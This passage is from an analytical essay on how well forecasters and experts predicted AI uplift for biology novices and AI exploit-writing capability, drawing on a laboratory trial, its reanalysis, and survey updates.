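The evidence on relative gains is much weaker. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. AI could therefore have doubled a small success rate without the trial detecting it.

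In Righetti's model, even doubling novices' laboratory success wouldn't raise epidemic risk much. Multiplying laboratory success by 1.42 for everyone except biology PhDs, with attempt rates unchanged, raises the reworked epidemic risk from 0.16% to 0.18% a year. Multiplying it by 2.62, the top of the interval, raises the risk to 0.23%, far below the 1.14% in his AI scenario. These calculations leave out any help to biology PhDs, who account for most of his baseline risk and whom the trial didn't study.

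The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't study the tasks at home, whereas a determined attacker could keep going for a year. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect of AI.

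### Why AI helped so little

AI gives novices much more help with work they can do entirely on a computer. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the AI systems often scored higher alone than novices did using them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest systems alone scored 55% to 61%.

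Participants in the laboratory trial also seem to have used the AI systems poorly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped a system identify what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

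Using the AI better might not have been enough, because its advice was often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, is a reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. It looked at the cloning task, where participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before starting the practical work. The AI group did worse than the internet group at only one tracked stage, which was finishing this task.

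The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them completed the task. That suggested a 21% success rate at the practical work, so lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, of whom 41% succeeded.

If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is probably too optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, it suggests that some of what looked like missing tacit knowledge was incorrect information, which a better AI system could correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that systems from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

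No trial with 2026 systems appears to have been published, so it is still untested whether novices would now do better in a laboratory. The other laboratory study of novices, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory and predates the newer systems. Slowness is a general problem for this kind of evidence. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four leading AI systems while it was running. Righetti proposes a new trial of several systems every six months, to check the benchmark tests that companies run before every release.

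### What the forecasters had predicted

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The table compares their median answers with the organisers' planning assumptions and the results. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| | Internet only | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
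|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' estimates were closest to both success rates, followed by biosecurity experts' and then virologists'. Virologists gave the highest estimates for novices, even though they know from experience how difficult this work is. But the samples were small, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

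Which group predicted the effect of AI more accurately depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The superforecasters' medians imply the smallest gain in percentage points, but the virologists' imply the smallest ratio. A risk model that multiplies its parameters uses the ratio. A virologist who overestimated both groups' results by the same factor would still have got the ratio right.

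The experts were also wrong about which tasks would be difficult. Hong's team had expected novices to struggle with cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Cloning and virus production were much harder than expected. Such opposite errors can partly cancel out in a model's total.

### How far the result moved them

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the results and one another's forecasts. They estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or costs $1 trillion. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

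That is a small change after such a surprising result, but laboratory success is only one part of the risk. The forecasters were similarly restrained in judging that a fivefold gain for novices would only about double the outbreak risk. Repeating the trial could show whether AI gives novices that gain, but not whether the gain would double the outbreak risk.

The forecasters' estimates were also much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest this is because the forecasters had seen the results and each other's predictions. The survey can't separate these two causes, and only agreement that comes from the results is a reason to trust the estimates more.

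Most forecasters also lowered their expectations for future trials. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They agreed closely about 2026, with the middle half of forecasts between 6% and 7.5%, but the result of a trial would be harder to predict than that narrow range suggests. With 77 people and a true success rate of 7%, chance alone would typically move the result by about three percentage points.

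The forecasters overestimated AI at first and may now be underestimating it. Their predictions stay close to the 2025 result, although the reanalysis suggests that newer systems give better advice.

### Capabilities that arrived early

Forecasts of test performance have been wrong in the opposite direction. In the 2025 biorisk survey, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. Williams and colleagues, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. They think AI had probably also reached another level the survey asked about, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Superforecasters made the same mistake as the experts, despite their good forecasting records.

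The worm survey asked when AI would let a quarter of lone professional hackers write elite exploits within three months. The executive summary of Halstead and Righetti's report gives median answers of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Participants answered in mid-2025, when AI was good at finding software flaws but poor at turning them into working exploits.

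In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced working exploits 181 times from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's earlier system, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced them only twice in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti now call the survey's dates conservative.

But Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has reached the level in the question. None of the exploits Anthropic described met all their criteria for an elite exploit. The most powerful one worked against software that runs on too few machines to qualify. The results also came from Anthropic's own experts, who had large computing budgets, while the survey question was about moderately skilled hackers using a system that anyone could download. Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations. Halstead and Righetti still find it hard to rule out that a freely available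 version without safeguards would be enough.

The later successes on AISI's Zero Energy range, which surprised AISI, make the 2031 date look even less likely. But the AI systems on that range worked without a human attacker's help. The forecasts may be badly wrong, but it is impossible to say by how many years because nobody has published the kind of study that the survey question describes.

### Wrong about the pace, right about the risk?

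An expert can be wrong about when a capability will arrive and still be right about what it would do. The two beliefs are separate terms in the overall estimate:

total risk = P(capability) × risk with it + P(no capability) × risk without it

Suppose an expert puts the chance that AI reaches a certain capability by 2028 at 10%, and the yearly epidemic risk at 1.5% with it and 0.3% without it. The overall yearly risk is then 0.42%. If the capability arrives early, the 10% becomes 100% and the overall risk rises to 1.5%. The expert badly misjudged the date, but a decision-maker who had both conditional estimates could switch to the 1.5% estimate.

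The same belief may affect both terms. Someone who thinks that elite exploits require rare human insight will expect AI to take a long time to write them, and may also underestimate how many people could use a system that can write them. Timing can also change the risk, because software companies would have less time to prepare for a capability that arrives in 2026 than for one that arrives in 2031. An estimate that assumes a late arrival could therefore be too low if the capability arrives early.

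The median expert had put the risk of a large epidemic in 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test by early 2026. Later in 2025, after o3 had done so, Parry and colleagues' first survey provided a rough comparison. Its median estimate for a very similar event was lower, at 0.3%.

The panels were different, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The later forecasters could also allow for safeguards, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened in 2025. But another explanation matters more for risk models. Someone who expected this result after 2030 would have taken its arrival by 2026 as a sign that AI in general was advancing very fast, and that other dangerous abilities would probably come with it. Once it had happened, forecasters could see which other abilities had come with it. A conditional estimate tied to a benchmark can therefore go out of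 date as soon as an AI system reaches the score, even if the estimate was reasonable when the expert gave it.

### What calibration questions could show

Questions with known answers can show which experts understand the measurable parts of a model. Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters on 12 such questions and looked separately at the most accurate fifth, which consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.18% before seeing the trial's results to 0.10% afterwards. The initial estimate for all forecasters was 0.3%.

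The better forecasters were slightly less worried, but they still disagreed widely. The middle half of their original estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference.

The 12 questions may also be a weaker test than 12 independent questions would be. If many of them depended on how well the same novices did, a forecaster who correctly guessed that the work was very hard would have scored well on several of them. A second trial would show whether the same 15 people do well again.

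A better set of questions would cover the other parameters too. For a cyber model, experts could predict next year's median ransom payment, the time users take to install an important security fix, or the score of the next major AI system on a new benchmark. Each answer would be known within about a year. An expert who predicts AI scores well but criminals' behaviour poorly should have more influence on the parameters for AI capability than on those for criminals' behaviour.

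Researchers could also use such questions to test whether misjudging the pace of AI affects conditional estimates. They could divide a panel into people who predicted recent capabilities well and people who expected them years too late, then compare how much risk each group expects from the same capability. If the groups gave similar answers, a decision-maker could worry less about the experts' poor record on dates. If the accurate group expected much more risk, the panel's median would probably be too low.
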